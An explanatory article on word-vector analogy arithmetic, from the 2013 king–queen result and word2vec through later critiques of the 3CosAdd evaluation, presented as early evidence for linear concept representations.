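# Word-vector arithmetic and analogy directions as early evidence for linear concepts

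## What are word vectors, and what does it mean for a concept to be a direction?

A word vector is a list of numbers that stands for a word inside a computer program. The program learns the list from text, usually a few hundred numbers per word, and words that people use in similar ways end up with similar lists. One can add and subtract these lists. In *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013) reported that the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is very close to the vector for "queen". This result became the best-known early evidence for what is now called the linear representation hypothesis, the much broader idea that neural networks represent concepts as directions in a space of numbers. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis in Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch formally define the hypothesis for large language models.

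### How a word becomes a vector

Linguists in the 1950s noticed that words with similar meanings tend to appear in similar contexts. Jurafsky and Martin (2025) illustrate this with the word "ongchoi" in *Embeddings*, a chapter of their textbook on language processing. A reader who sees "ongchoi" described as sauteed with garlic, served over rice and paired with salty sauces will guess that it is a leafy green, because "spinach" and "chard" appear in the same contexts.

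The simplest way to give a program the same information is to count how often each word in the vocabulary appears near the word of interest, say within four words on either side, across a large body of text. In Wikipedia, "pie" occurs near "cherry" 442 times and near "digital" 5 times, while "computer" occurs near "cherry" twice and near "digital" 1,670 times. A word's row of counts is already a word vector, but it is unwieldy because it has one entry for every word in the vocabulary, often 10,000 to 50,000, and nearly all of them are zero. From the late 1980s, researchers used a method called latent semantic analysis to compress tables of this sort into about 300 numbers per item.

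Word2vec, a 2013 software package from Google, instead learns short vectors by predicting words. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) described its two models. CBOW (continuous bag of words) averages the vectors of the neighbouring words and predicts the word in the middle. It ignores the order of the neighbours and worked best with four on each side. Skip-gram starts from one word and predicts the words around it, up to ten places away in the paper's experiments, with less weight on the distant ones. Both models drop the hidden layer that had made earlier neural language models slow to train, so they could learn good vectors from 1.6 billion words in less than a day.

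The usual training recipe for skip-gram turns prediction into a yes-or-no question. Every word starts with random numbers, in fact with two vectors, one (*w*) for when it is the target and one (*c*) for when it is somebody else's neighbour. Suppose the text contains "tablespoon of apricot jam". The model multiplies the target vector of "apricot" and the neighbour vector of "jam" entry by entry and adds up the products. That sum is the dot product, *c · w*. A logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), squashes it into a number between 0 and 1, which serves as the model's estimate of the probability that "jam" really does occur near "apricot". The model then repeats the calculation for a few words drawn at random, such as "Tolstoy" and "matrix", where the right answer is no. Training reduces the loss

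L = −[ log σ(*c*_jam · *w*) + log σ(−*c*_Tolstoy · *w*) + log σ(−*c*_matrix · *w*) ]

by nudging "apricot" and "jam" towards each other and pushing "apricot" away from the two random words. After a great many such nudges the prediction task has done its job, and the programmer keeps only the vectors. Two words with much the same neighbours will have received much the same nudges, which is why they end up close together. Nothing in the loss mentions analogies, gender or royalty. The same goes for GloVe, a rival method from 2014 that fits its vectors to the co-occurrence counts directly.

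Vectors of this kind are static, meaning that each word has the same vector in every sentence. "Bank" has one vector for both rivers and money. *Transformers* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) explains that a transformer, the type of network behind today's large language models, also starts with a fixed vector for each token (a word or a piece of one), but then passes it through a stack of layers, anywhere from 12 to 96 or more. Each layer adds information from the tokens that came before, and the result at a given layer is called the token's hidden state. In a sentence about walking along a pond, the hidden state for "bank" can take on the riverside meaning. Because a transformer has a different vector for "king" at every layer and in every sentence, anyone who wants to repeat word2vec's king and queen arithmetic inside one has to decide which vector to use.

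### Offsets and directions in a toy example

Real word vectors have too many coordinates to picture, but two are enough to show the geometry. In the table's invented vectors, the first coordinate represents gender and the second represents royalty.

| Word | Gender | Royalty |
|---|---|---|
| man | −1 | 1 |
| woman | 1 | 1 |
| king | −1 | 3 |
| queen | 1 | 3 |
| monarch | 0 | 3 |

The offset from one word to another is the difference between their vectors. Woman minus man is (1 − (−1), 1 − 1) = (2, 0), and queen minus king is also (2, 0). The four words therefore form the corners of a parallelogram, and the sum closes exactly:

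king − man + woman = (−1 + 1 + 1, 3 − 1 + 1) = (1, 3) = queen.

The standard notation for the analogy "man is to woman as king is to queen" is man : woman :: king : queen. The general form is a : a* :: b : b*, and the arithmetic predicts that b* lies at b − a + a*.

With real vectors there is almost never a word at the exact spot, so one looks for the nearest word, which requires a measure of closeness. One candidate is the dot product, which for king and queen is (−1)(1) + (3)(3) = 8. But the dot product grows with the length of the vectors, and with raw counts common words have longer vectors simply because they are common. Dividing the dot product by both lengths removes the effect of length and gives the cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. King and queen each have length √10, so their cosine similarity is 8/10 = 0.8. A value of 1 means that two vectors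 point the same way, 0 that they are perpendicular (as man and woman happen to be in this example), and −1 that they point in opposite directions. The point (1, 3) has a cosine similarity of 1 with queen, 0.95 with monarch and 0.89 with woman, so the search returns queen. Using the Wikipedia counts for "pie", "data" and "computer", Jurafsky and Martin get a cosine similarity of 0.996 for "digital" and "information" but only 0.018 for "cherry" and "information".

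An offset's direction ignores its length. The offsets (2, 0) and (10, 0) have the same direction, which we can write as the length-one vector (1, 0). A word's position along this direction is its dot product with that vector, which is 1 for queen and woman, −1 for king and man, and 0 for monarch. Calling gender a direction means that some such vector exists and that words are arranged along it by gender.

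The coordinates in the toy example have labels, but the individual numbers in a word2vec vector have no clear interpretation. A concept can still be a direction when no single coordinate represents it, as rotating the toy plane shows. After a turn of about 53 degrees, man is at (−1.4, −0.2), woman at (−0.2, 1.4), king at (−3, 1) and queen at (−1.8, 2.6). Neither coordinate represents gender any more, but both offsets are now (1.2, 1.6), and the dot product with (0.6, 0.8) is still −1 for man and king and 1 for woman and queen.

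### Parallel offsets, linear readout and steering

The phrase "gender is a direction" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

Saying that a concept is a direction can mean that word pairs sharing a relation differ by roughly the same vector, called an offset. Mikolov, Yih and Zweig claimed this, so that "apple" minus "apples" is about equal to "car" minus "cars". One can check the claim directly by comparing offsets, or indirectly by adding one pair's offset to a word from another pair and finding the word whose vector is closest to the result.

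Calling a concept a direction can mean that a linear function of a word's vector predicts the property. Such a function is a weighted sum of the vector's coordinates, perhaps with a cutoff that separates yes from no. Researchers look for one by training a linear probe. They fit the weights to vectors with known labels, without needing to pair the words, and then test the probe on words not used in the fitting.

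Or it can mean that adding a vector changes what a model does. For instance, adding a "gender vector" to a language model's hidden states might make it write "she" where it would have written "he". This is called steering, and it requires a later computation that takes the altered vector as input. A table of word2vec vectors has no such computation, so adding a vector to "king" only gives a point near some other word. Park and colleagues distinguish the last two uses in similar terms, as interpreting a model's representations and controlling its behaviour.

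With a small change to the toy example, linear readout succeeds but parallel offsets fail. The first coordinate still tracks gender, and the second stands for everything else about the word.

| Pair | Male word | Female word | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| man, woman | (−1, 1) | (1, 1) | (2, 0) |
| king, queen | (−1, 3) | (1, 7) | (2, 4) |
| uncle, aunt | (−1, 7) | (1, 3) | (2, −4) |

The first coordinate separates all six words by gender, so a linear probe would score 100%. But the offsets point in different directions. The king–queen and uncle–aunt offsets have a cosine similarity of −0.6, which puts them about 127 degrees apart, and king − man + woman is (1, 3), which is now the position of "aunt". Each offset contains the same gender step of 2, but in two of the three pairs the other differences between the words are twice as large. Real words could easily behave like this, because queens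 differ from kings in more than gender and texts discuss them in different contexts.

Parallel offsets do not guarantee linear readout either. Suppose man is at 0, woman at 2, king at 3 and queen at 5 on a single line. Both offsets are 2, but no cut-off separates man and king from woman and queen. A direction can also support readout without supporting steering. If the next layer of a network used only the second coordinate in the table above, a probe could still read gender perfectly from the first coordinate, but adding any amount to the first coordinate would not change the output.

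### The idea before 2013

The parallelogram method for solving analogies came from psychology. In *A Model for Analogical Reasoning*, Rumelhart and Abrahamson (1973) proposed that people hold concepts as points in a space and solve A : B :: C : ? by looking for the concept nearest to C + B − A. They first illustrated this by assigning eight kinship terms by hand to the corners of a cube, with coordinates of 0 or 1. For Son : Daughter :: Uncle : ?, the formula gives exactly (1, 1, 1), the corner for Aunt.

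A real test required a space they had not built themselves, so they used one that the psychologist Nancy Henley had derived from people's ratings of how different 30 mammals were from one another. Three dimensions, roughly size, ferocity and humanness, accounted for the ratings fairly well. Thirty-five students then answered 30 questions such as rat : pig :: goat : ?, ranking four options each time. The option closest to the computed point received 70.9% of the first choices, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. In another experiment, the students learned about invented animals only through analogies. Their ratings of how much a "bof", a "dax" or a "zuk" differed from each real animal correlated at 0.90 or higher with the distances in the space. These are good results, but they cover only 30 animals and three dimensions.

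The parallelogram model has done less well at explaining how people think about analogies between ordinary words. Peterson, Chen and Griffiths tested it with word2vec and GloVe vectors in *Parallelograms revisited* (2020). It predicted the most popular human answer fairly well, but a cruder rule based only on word similarity better matched the whole distribution of answers. In *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy* (2026), Liu, Marjieh and colleagues suspected that people may be poor at producing analogies. They gave the same 846 problems to six language models. Human raters scored the answers from five of the models above people's answers, by less than a fifth of a point on a seven-point scale, and answers that fit the parallelogram more closely tended to get higher ratings. So the parallelogram may describe what makes an analogy good better than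 it describes how people come up with one. But Liu and colleagues measured the fit in GloVe vectors, so their results don't show whether the language models have this geometry internally.

Rumelhart and Abrahamson's vectors came from human judgements. The idea that a network could learn its own vectors goes back at least to Hinton's *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts* (1986). Hinton trained a small network on two family trees of 12 people each, one English and one Italian, with the same structure. Given "Colin" and "aunt", for example, the network had to name Colin's aunts. Each person had a separate input unit, so the input contained no information about which people were similar. The connections from that unit to a layer of six units formed a six-number vector for the person.

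The trees contain 104 facts of this kind. Hinton trained the network on 100 of them, and it got all four of the others right in one run and three in a second. One of the six units separated the English from the Italians. Another encoded generation, with the middle generation at an intermediate value, and a third encoded the branch of the family. Nobody had supplied these features. None of the six units encoded sex, which surprised Hinton at first. The likely reason is that words like "aunt" and "nephew" already determine the sex of the answer, so encoding the sex of the person in the question would not have improved the network's predictions. Training puts a feature into the vectors when it helps with the task, so a feature that seems obvious to people can be missing.

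Hinton did no arithmetic on these vectors. The 2013 experiments applied the 1973 parallelogram rule to vectors that a network had learned for about 82,000 words.

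## What did the 2013 analogy experiments do and find?

The king and queen result predates word2vec. Mikolov, Yih and Zweig did the work at Microsoft Research, and their vectors came from a recurrent neural network, a language model that goes through a text one word at a time and predicts the next word. At each step *t* the network updates its hidden layer *s*:

s(t) = f(U w(t) + W s(t−1))

Here w(t) is a list with a 1 in the position of the current word and 0 everywhere else, s(t−1) is the hidden layer from the previous step, and f is the logistic function. U and W are tables of weights that the network learns. Each word has its own column in U, which is its word vector, and multiplying U by w(t) selects the current word's column. Training adjusts the weights to make the words that actually come next more probable.

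The researchers trained their networks on 320 million words of broadcast news. They made vectors with 80, 320 and 640 numbers per word, plus a set with 1,600 that combined several networks. For comparison, they ran latent semantic analysis on the same text.

### 8,000 questions about grammar

The analogy questions in this paper all tested grammar, and king and queen served only as an illustration. The researchers labelled 267 million words of newspaper text by part of speech and picked 100 of the most frequent words in each of four groups: comparative adjectives, plural nouns, possessive nouns and base-form verbs. They matched each word at random with five others from its group and turned the matches into questions such as good : better :: rough : ? and see : saw :: return : ?. Each of the eight patterns had 1,000 questions, because 100 words with five partners give 500 questions and each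 question also appears in reverse (saw : see :: returned : ?). Later researchers call this collection the MSR test set, after Microsoft Research.

Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Linguistic Regularities in Sparse and Explicit Word Representations*, gave the method for answering the questions the name 3CosAdd. For a question a : a\* :: b : ?, it returns

b\* = argmax over x in V of cos(x, b − a + a\*)

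where V is the vocabulary without a, a\* and b, and "argmax" means the x that gives the largest value. If every word vector has length one, the cosine splits into three:

cos(x, b − a + a\*) = [cos(x, b) − cos(x, a) + cos(x, a\*)] / ‖b − a + a\*‖

The length in the denominator is the same for every candidate, so it doesn't affect which word is chosen. For man : woman :: king : ?, the method therefore amounts to looking for a word similar to "king" and "woman" and dissimilar to "man".

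Church ran this question and printed the cosines for the ten best candidates in *Word2Vec* (2016). Four are enough to show the calculation.

| Candidate | Cosine with king | Cosine with man | Cosine with woman | king − man + woman | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| queen | 0.65 | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| monarch | 0.64 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| princess | 0.52 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
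| kings | 0.71 | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.59 | 0.52 |

The program looks up the vectors for "king", "man" and "woman", scales each to length one, and computes king − man + woman. It then takes the cosine between the result and every other word's vector in the vocabulary. The cosines of "queen" with "king", "man" and "woman" are 0.65, 0.17 and 0.32, which combine to 0.65 − 0.17 + 0.32 = 0.80. Dividing by the length of the combined vector, about 1.13, gives 0.71, the highest score. "Kings" is more similar to "king" than "queen" is, but it scores lower because its cosine with "woman" is close to zero.

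A cosine of 0.71 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees, so "queen" is well away from the computed point, unlike in the toy example, where the parallelogram closed exactly. The famous result means that no other candidate was nearer.

The sum can also give the wrong answer when one of the three cosines is much larger than the others. For London : England :: Baghdad : ?, Levy and Goldberg got "Mosul", an Iraqi city, instead of "Iraq". "Iraq" is slightly more similar to "England" than "Mosul" is (0.153 against 0.130), but "Mosul" is much more similar to "Baghdad" (0.755 against 0.631), and this larger difference outweighs the smaller one.

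On the 8,000 grammar questions, the network vectors with 1,600 numbers per word got 39.6% right. The best latent semantic analysis vectors, with 320 numbers per word, got 16.5%. Guessing would get a small fraction of a percent, since the answer can be any word in the vocabulary. Comparing these two scores is a little unfair because no latent semantic analysis vectors had 1,600 numbers, but the gap is just as wide when both methods use 640 (34.7% against 11.3%). The 1,600-number network vectors did much better on verbs (62.2%) than on nouns (29.2%) or adjectives (23.9%).

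Not all neural-network vectors scored well. Mikolov, Yih and Zweig also tested published vectors from two other neural models, using the 6,632 questions whose words were in every model's vocabulary. Collobert and Weston's vectors scored at most 5.0%. Mnih and Hinton's, trained on only 37 million words, reached 18.7%, about the same as the smallest recurrent-network vectors (19.0%).

### Ranking pairs by relation

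For relations of meaning, the same paper used an existing dataset from SemEval-2012, a competition for language-processing systems. The dataset covers 79 relations, each with three or four example pairs, and the task is to rank other pairs by how well they fit the relation. For instance, given clothing : shirt, the program must judge how well dish : bowl fits the same relation. It scores each pair against every example pair and averages the results. It doesn't search the vocabulary, because the dataset supplies both words.

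The measure of success was Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when the program's order matches the reference order perfectly and about 0 when the two are unrelated. The best network vectors averaged 0.275 over the 69 test relations, a weak correlation but higher than the previous best system's 0.230, even though nobody had tuned the vectors for the task. Latent semantic analysis scored 0.149. The Association for Computational Linguistics' results page, *SemEval-2012 Task 2 (State of the art)*, lists 0.018 for random ordering.

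The paper describes the scoring as the usual cosine between b − a + a\* and b\*. According to Levy and Goldberg, who tried to reproduce the result and then wrote to the researchers, the SemEval scores actually came from a different formula, which they call PairDirection:

cos(b\* − b, a\* − a)

This compares the two offsets with each other and ignores their lengths, so it is a more direct test than the grammar questions of whether related pairs share a direction.

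Levy and Goldberg then tried both formulas on word2vec vectors. PairDirection was more accurate than 3CosAdd on SemEval (44.8% against 38.5%) but much less accurate on the MSR questions (9.3% against 54.0%), where the program has to find the answer in the whole vocabulary. They attribute the difference to the SemEval pairs already consisting of related words, which leaves only the direction to judge. In the whole vocabulary, many words lie in roughly the right direction from "king" but have nothing to do with royalty. 3CosAdd avoids them by also requiring the answer to be near the question words. A high 3CosAdd score therefore partly measures closeness and isn't the share of word pairs with parallel offsets.

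### The word2vec paper and the Google test set

Mikolov had moved to Google by the time the first paper appeared, and there he, Corrado and colleagues built a larger test that used the same open-search format for questions about meaning. The Google test set has 8,869 semantic questions in five categories: common capitals, all capitals, currencies, American cities and their states, and male and female family words. It also has 10,675 grammatical questions in nine categories, including plurals, past tenses, adverbs (rapid to rapidly) and opposites formed with a prefix (ethical to unethical).

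The 19,544 questions come from short lists of word pairs. The researchers wrote out the pairs for each category by hand and then combined them into questions. A list of 68 cities and their states gave about 2,500 questions. The family category has 506, the number produced when each of 23 pairs serves as the example for the other 22. Church found that the whole test set uses only 905 different words. One badly placed word can therefore spoil dozens of questions, so the questions are far from independent and provide less evidence than their number suggests.

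An answer counts only if it is exactly the expected word. Synonyms count as mistakes, which is one reason Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues thought a score of 100% was probably impossible. Google's scoring program, *compute-accuracy* (2013), excludes from the total any question containing a word for which the model has no vector. It can also restrict the search to the most frequent words, typically 30,000, which makes the task easier because there are fewer possible wrong answers.

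The table gives percentage scores with full vocabularies. The feedforward network is an older, slower kind of language model that predicts the next word from a fixed number of preceding words.

| Model | Numbers per word | Training words | Semantic | Grammatical | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | 640 | 320 million | 8.6 | 36.5 | 24.6 |
| CBOW | 300 | 783 million | 15.5 | 53.1 | 36.1 |
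| Skip-gram | 300 | 783 million | 50.0 | 55.9 | 53.3 |
| Feedforward network | 100 | 6 billion | 34.2 | 64.5 | 50.8 |
| CBOW | 1,000 | 6 billion | 57.3 | 68.9 | 63.7 |
| Skip-gram | 1,000 | 6 billion | 66.1 | 65.1 | 65.6 |

Vectors of the kind used in the first paper, shown in the first row, got fewer than one in eleven semantic questions right. The king and queen example showed something such vectors could do, but it was not typical of their results. Most of the rows don't show which design is best, because the models also differ in size and training text. In the two 300-number rows, which do allow a fair comparison, skip-gram and CBOW were about equally accurate on grammar questions, but skip-gram was more than three times as accurate on semantic ones.

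More text and longer vectors each improved accuracy, but increasing both improved it much more. In CBOW runs limited to the 30,000 most frequent words, vectors of 50 numbers trained on 24 million words scored 13.4%. Increasing only the vector length, to 600, raised the score to 24.0%, and increasing only the text, to 783 million words, raised it to 23.2%. Increasing both raised it to 50.4%.

Scores kept rising after the paper. The project page for Google's *word2vec* mentions results above 70%, and GloVe later reached 81.9% on the semantic half, according to ACL's *Google analogy test set (State of the art)*. Many later studies used vectors that Google had trained on about 100 billion words of news and released. With these vectors, Church got 91% right for comparatives (young : younger) but only 29% for adverbs (usual : usually).

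### Right and wrong answers

Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues also published a table of answers from a mid-sized model, the 300-number skip-gram in the third row above. They estimated that it would score only about 60% under the exact-match rule. Here are some of the answers, sorted into right and wrong.

| Example pair | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| France : Paris | Japan : Tokyo, Italy : Rome | |
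| copper : Cu | gold : Au, zinc : Zn | uranium : plutonium |
| big : bigger | quick : quicker, cold : colder | small : larger |
| Berlusconi : Silvio | Obama : Barack, Sarkozy : Nicolas | Putin : Medvedev |
| Microsoft : Ballmer | Apple : Jobs | Google : Yahoo, IBM : McNealy |
| Japan : sushi | Germany : bratwurst | France : tapas |

Most of the mistakes are on topic. Plutonium is another radioactive element and Medvedev another Russian president, so in both cases the search found a close relative of the third word and missed the relation. This is the same kind of error as "Mosul". "Larger" is different, since it is a comparative, as the question requires, but of the wrong adjective. (McNealy ran Sun Microsystems, another computer company.)

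When the researchers averaged the offsets of ten example pairs instead of using just one, the accuracy of their best model rose by about 10 percentage points. The earlier toy table shows why averaging might help. The king–queen offset (2, 4) and the uncle–aunt offset (2, −4) average to (2, 0), which is exactly the gender step. The improvement is also evidence that the pairs in a relation don't all have exactly the same offset, since one example would then work as well as ten.

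### "Constant vector offsets"

That claim comes from the first paper, in which Mikolov, Yih and Zweig wrote of "constant vector offsets". Later in 2013, Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues wrote more cautiously in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases* that "many of these patterns can be represented as linear translations". In their example, Madrid − Spain + France was closer to "Paris" than to any other word.

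All three papers use the word "surprisingly". The results were surprising because the recurrent network had learned only to predict the next word in news broadcasts, and nothing in its training rewarded equal offsets. It also had no information about spelling, so "apple" and "apples" were as unrelated at the start of training as "apple" and "car". Mikolov, Yih and Zweig called their results "byproducts" of this training.

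The word2vec scores are weaker evidence that this structure arises on its own, because Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues designed the models to do well at this arithmetic and used analogy accuracy to compare designs, vector lengths and amounts of text. Some of the rise from 24.6% to 65.6% therefore comes from choosing whatever scored best on the test. That doesn't explain why the structure existed in the first place, and the first paper had already found it in a network not designed for analogies.

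The two main papers also differ on a detail of the search. The formula in the first paper searches all words for the best match, and the text mentions no exceptions. In the final version of the word2vec paper, from September 2013, the researchers say they discard the question words, a remark missing from an earlier draft. Google's scoring program also skips a, a\* and b, so it cannot return "king" for man : woman :: king : ?. Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019) found in *Fair is Better than Sensational* that accuracy falls steeply without this rule.

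## How much of the score comes from excluding the question's own words?

3CosAdd excludes the three words in the question from its possible answers. Without this rule, it usually returns b, the third word, so it completes "man is to woman as king is to" with "king". We need to know how much of a high score depends on this rule before we can use the score as evidence about offsets.

### Why "king" beats "queen"

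With word vectors of length one, 3CosAdd returns the word x that has the largest value of

cos(x, b) − cos(x, a) + cos(x, a\*)

Levy and Goldberg describe this sum as a balancing act between two attractors (b and a\*) and one repeller (a).

Now let x be b itself. Its cosine with b is 1, the highest possible value, and every other candidate starts with less. The table works this out for man : woman :: king : ? with illustrative cosines. (The "queen" row matches the values that Church printed.)

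| Candidate | Cosine with king | Cosine with man | Cosine with woman | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| king | 1.00 | 0.23 | 0.13 | 0.90 |
| queen | 0.65 | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.80 |
| woman | 0.13 | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.37 |
| man | 0.23 | 1.00 | 0.76 | −0.01 |

"King" scores 0.90 and "queen" 0.80, so "queen" wins only if the rule excludes "king". The gender part of the sum, which is the cosine with "woman" minus the cosine with "man", favours "queen" by 0.25 (+0.15 for "queen" and −0.10 for "king"). But the cosine with "king" favours "king" by 0.35, because it is 1 for "king" itself and 0.65 for "queen".

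The same comparison works for any analogy. Rearranging the two sums shows that b\* beats b when

(b\* − b) · (a\* − a) > 1 − cos(b, b\*)

The left side is large when the two offsets are long and point the same way. The right side is large when b and b\* are far apart, and for vectors of length one it equals half the squared length of b\* − b. If the two offsets are equally long, b\* scores higher than b only when the angle between them is less than 60 degrees. In the example, the offsets have a cosine similarity of 0.43, an angle of about 64 degrees, and the king–queen offset is also the longer one, so "queen" scores lower than "king". But 0.43 is still well above 0, the cosine of perpendicular offsets. Two pairs can therefore share a good part of their direction and still fail the test when the question's own words are allowed as answers, so failing it doesn't rule out a shared direction.

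### Scores without the rule

In *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, Linzen (2016) ran the Google test set on skip-gram vectors and allowed every word as an answer. The search returned b in 93% of cases and a\* in another 5%, which leaves at most 2% for correct answers.

Two other papers found a smaller but still large drop in accuracy with other vectors. *The word analogy testing caveat* (Schluter, 2018) tested GloVe vectors of several lengths. *The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors* (Rogers, Drozd and Li, 2017) used the Bigger Analogy Test Set (BATS, 2016), which has 98,000 questions made from 40 relations with 50 word pairs each. The table gives 3CosAdd's accuracy in percent.

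| Source | Vectors | Test set | Question words excluded | Question words allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nissim and colleagues | word2vec, 300 numbers | Google | 74 | 21 |
| Schluter | GloVe, 50 numbers | Google | 46.2 | 30.4 |
| Schluter | GloVe, 100 numbers | Google | 63.2 | 33.5 |
| Schluter | GloVe, 300 numbers | Google | 71.9 | 19.4 |
| Schluter | GloVe, 300 numbers | MSR | 61.6 | 11.9 |
| Rogers and colleagues | GloVe, 300 numbers | BATS | 26.1 | 6.0 |

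When a question word ranked first in Schluter's tests on the Google set, it was b, the partner of the correct answer, 99% of the time. On that set, the 300-dimensional GloVe vectors did best when the question's words were excluded and worst when they were allowed. One possible reason is that longer vectors spread words further apart. That would leave fewer words close enough to outrank b\* when b is excluded, but would also put b\* further behind b when b is allowed.

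Without the rule, the correct answer often ranks just behind b. When Rogers and colleagues counted how often the answer was among the top three candidates, accuracy on BATS was 38.8% with the rule and 34.0% without it, so the rule made little difference. For inflections, such as plurals and past tenses, the correct word came first only 10.5% of the time without the rule, but was in the top three 72.2% of the time. So the rule mostly helps by removing a word ranked just above the correct answer. These results don't show whether the offset brought b\* near the top or b\* was already close to b.

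The rule also bars only the exact words in the question, so close variants of them can still be returned. In *Insights into Analogy Completion from the Biomedical Domain*, Newman-Griffis, Lai and Fosler-Lussier (2017) worked with medical terms, many of which have several near-identical variants. One question relates a chemical name to "aspirin" and asks for the counterpart of "intravenous immunoglobulins". The top guesses included "aspirin prophylaxis" and "low-dose aspirin", partly because they built each phrase's vector by averaging the vectors of its words, which made phrases that shared a word similar.

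### Getting the right answer without the offset

Linzen examined what the offset contributes by removing some or all of it and rerunning the test, with the question words excluded as usual. For example, the correct answer to debug : debugging :: scream : ? is "screaming".

| Method | Returns the word nearest to | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| 3CosAdd | b − a + a\* | scream − debug + debugging |
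| Ignore-a | b + a\* | scream + debugging |
| Only-b | b | scream |
| Add-opposite | b + a − a\* | scream + debug − debugging |

Only-b returns the nearest neighbour of "scream" and ignores the example pair. If that neighbour is "screaming", 3CosAdd could get the question right even if the two offsets had nothing in common. Ignore-a returns a word similar to both "scream" and "debugging", so it can find the "-ing" form without any subtraction. Add-opposite moves away from "scream" in the wrong direction, so it can succeed only if the space around "scream" is so empty that "screaming" is still the nearest word.

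For plurals, Only-b got 70% right, and even Add-opposite got 45%. According to Rogers and colleagues, 3CosAdd improved on Only-b by just 10 percentage points, so most of its success with plurals shows that singular and plural forms are close together and provides little evidence about whether they differ by a constant offset. The baselines did poorly on superlatives, so 3CosAdd's correct answers there are better evidence of a constant offset.

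The offset looks better in averages over the test set. Linzen compared three sets of vectors that differed only in the context window, the number of neighbouring words on each side that the model used in training. These are the overall accuracies in percent.

| Context window | 3CosAdd | Ignore-a | Only-b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 words | 53 | 12 | 11 |
| 5 words | 60 | 31 | 24 |
| 10 words | 58 | 26 points lower, at 32 | 25 |

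3CosAdd beat the baselines in every category in the five-word vectors, so the example pair carries information about the answer. The two-word vectors have the lowest 3CosAdd score, which is the usual measure, but they provide the most evidence for shared offsets because they have the largest advantage over both baselines.

Mahajan, Freestone and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era*, report a nearest-neighbour baseline next to 3CosAdd for BATS. With word2vec vectors, 3CosAdd got 77.5% of inflections right and the baseline 39.4%. For relations such as synonyms and antonyms, 3CosAdd got 6.2% right and the baseline 6.6%. They also fed single words into the language model Llama 3 and used the final hidden states as vectors. With these vectors, 3CosAdd got 7.9% of inflections right and the baseline 10.0%, so the 3CosAdd score is not evidence for an offset.

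### Asking the question backwards

Reversing debug : debugging :: scream : ? gives debugging : debug :: screaming : ?. This changes only the sign of the offset, so if accuracy depended entirely on a shared offset, it should be about the same in both directions. Nearest neighbours aren't symmetric in this way. The word closest to "Athens" could be "Greece" while the word closest to "Greece" is another country.

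When Linzen reversed the questions, accuracy fell by 11 percentage points on average. 3CosAdd, which uses the offset, generally lost the most accuracy in the same categories as Only-b, which doesn't. The correlation between the two methods' changes was 0.72.

The largest drop was for American cities and their states, from 69% to 17%. This case slightly understates how well the offset works, because several cities lie in the same state. Illinois : Chicago :: California : ? has many sensible answers, but the test accepts only one. Accuracy also fell for common capitals, from 90% to 53%, even though countries and capitals match one to one.

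### Scoring direction alone

PairDirection, the formula behind the 2013 SemEval scores, avoids the pull of b by ignoring closeness. It chooses the x for which the direction of x − b is most similar to that of a\* − a. With word2vec vectors, it got 14.5% of the Google questions right, compared with 62.7% for 3CosAdd.

The 14.5% is how often PairDirection found the right answer by choosing the word whose offset fit best from Levy and Goldberg's vocabulary of 189,533 words, not the share of pairs with parallel offsets. Guessing would score almost nothing on this task, but the low score shows that direction alone seldom identifies the answer in an open search. One can test whether related pairs share a direction by comparing their offsets without any search, as Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020) did in *Analogies minus analogy test*.

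### Multiplying instead of adding

Levy and Goldberg also tried to fix the weakness that makes 3CosAdd answer "Mosul" instead of "Iraq", namely that one large cosine can decide the whole sum. Their alternative, 3CosMul, multiplies and divides the same three cosines:

b\* = argmax over x in V of cos(x, b) · cos(x, a\*) / (cos(x, a) + ε)

Here ε is 0.001 and prevents division by zero. Cosines between neural word vectors can be negative, so each cosine c is first converted to (c + 1)/2, which lies between 0 and 1.

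They compared word2vec with an older kind of word vector, made without a neural network. Each entry in these vectors stands for one word in one position near the target word, such as "majesty" directly before it. Its value is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between the target and that neighbor, which is the logarithm of how much more often they occur together than chance predicts. Negative values are set to zero. The vectors are sparse, meaning that most entries are zero. Each has roughly 750,000 entries, about four for every word in the vocabulary, but half of the words have at most 415 nonzero entries.

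In the sparse vectors, the Baghdad question looks like this.

| Candidate | Cosine with Baghdad | Cosine with London | Cosine with England | 3CosAdd | 3CosMul |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosul | 0.244 | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.244 | 0.236 |
| Iraq | 0.206 | 0.038 | 0.049 | 0.217 | 0.259 |

In the sum, Mosul's 0.038 advantage in cosine with Baghdad easily outweighs Iraq's 0.018 advantage in cosine with England. Multiplication compares ratios instead. Iraq's cosine with England is 58% higher than Mosul's, while Mosul's cosine with Baghdad is only 18% higher than Iraq's. "Iraq" therefore scores higher overall, even though its higher cosine with London lowers its score.

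Levy and Goldberg trained both kinds of vectors on the same 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia. Their results on the Google test set, in percent, were as follows.

| Vectors | PairDirection | 3CosAdd | 3CosMul |
|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 14.5 | 62.7 | 66.7 |
| Sparse | 0.8 | 45.1 | 68.2 |

With 3CosMul, the sparse vectors do slightly better than word2vec, except on the MSR questions, where they do slightly worse (56.8% against 59.1%). Levy and Goldberg conclude that the regularities are already in the co-occurrence counts, and that the neural network preserves them, rather than discovering them, when training compresses the counts into a few hundred numbers. This makes the analogy scores much weaker evidence for anything special about neural networks.

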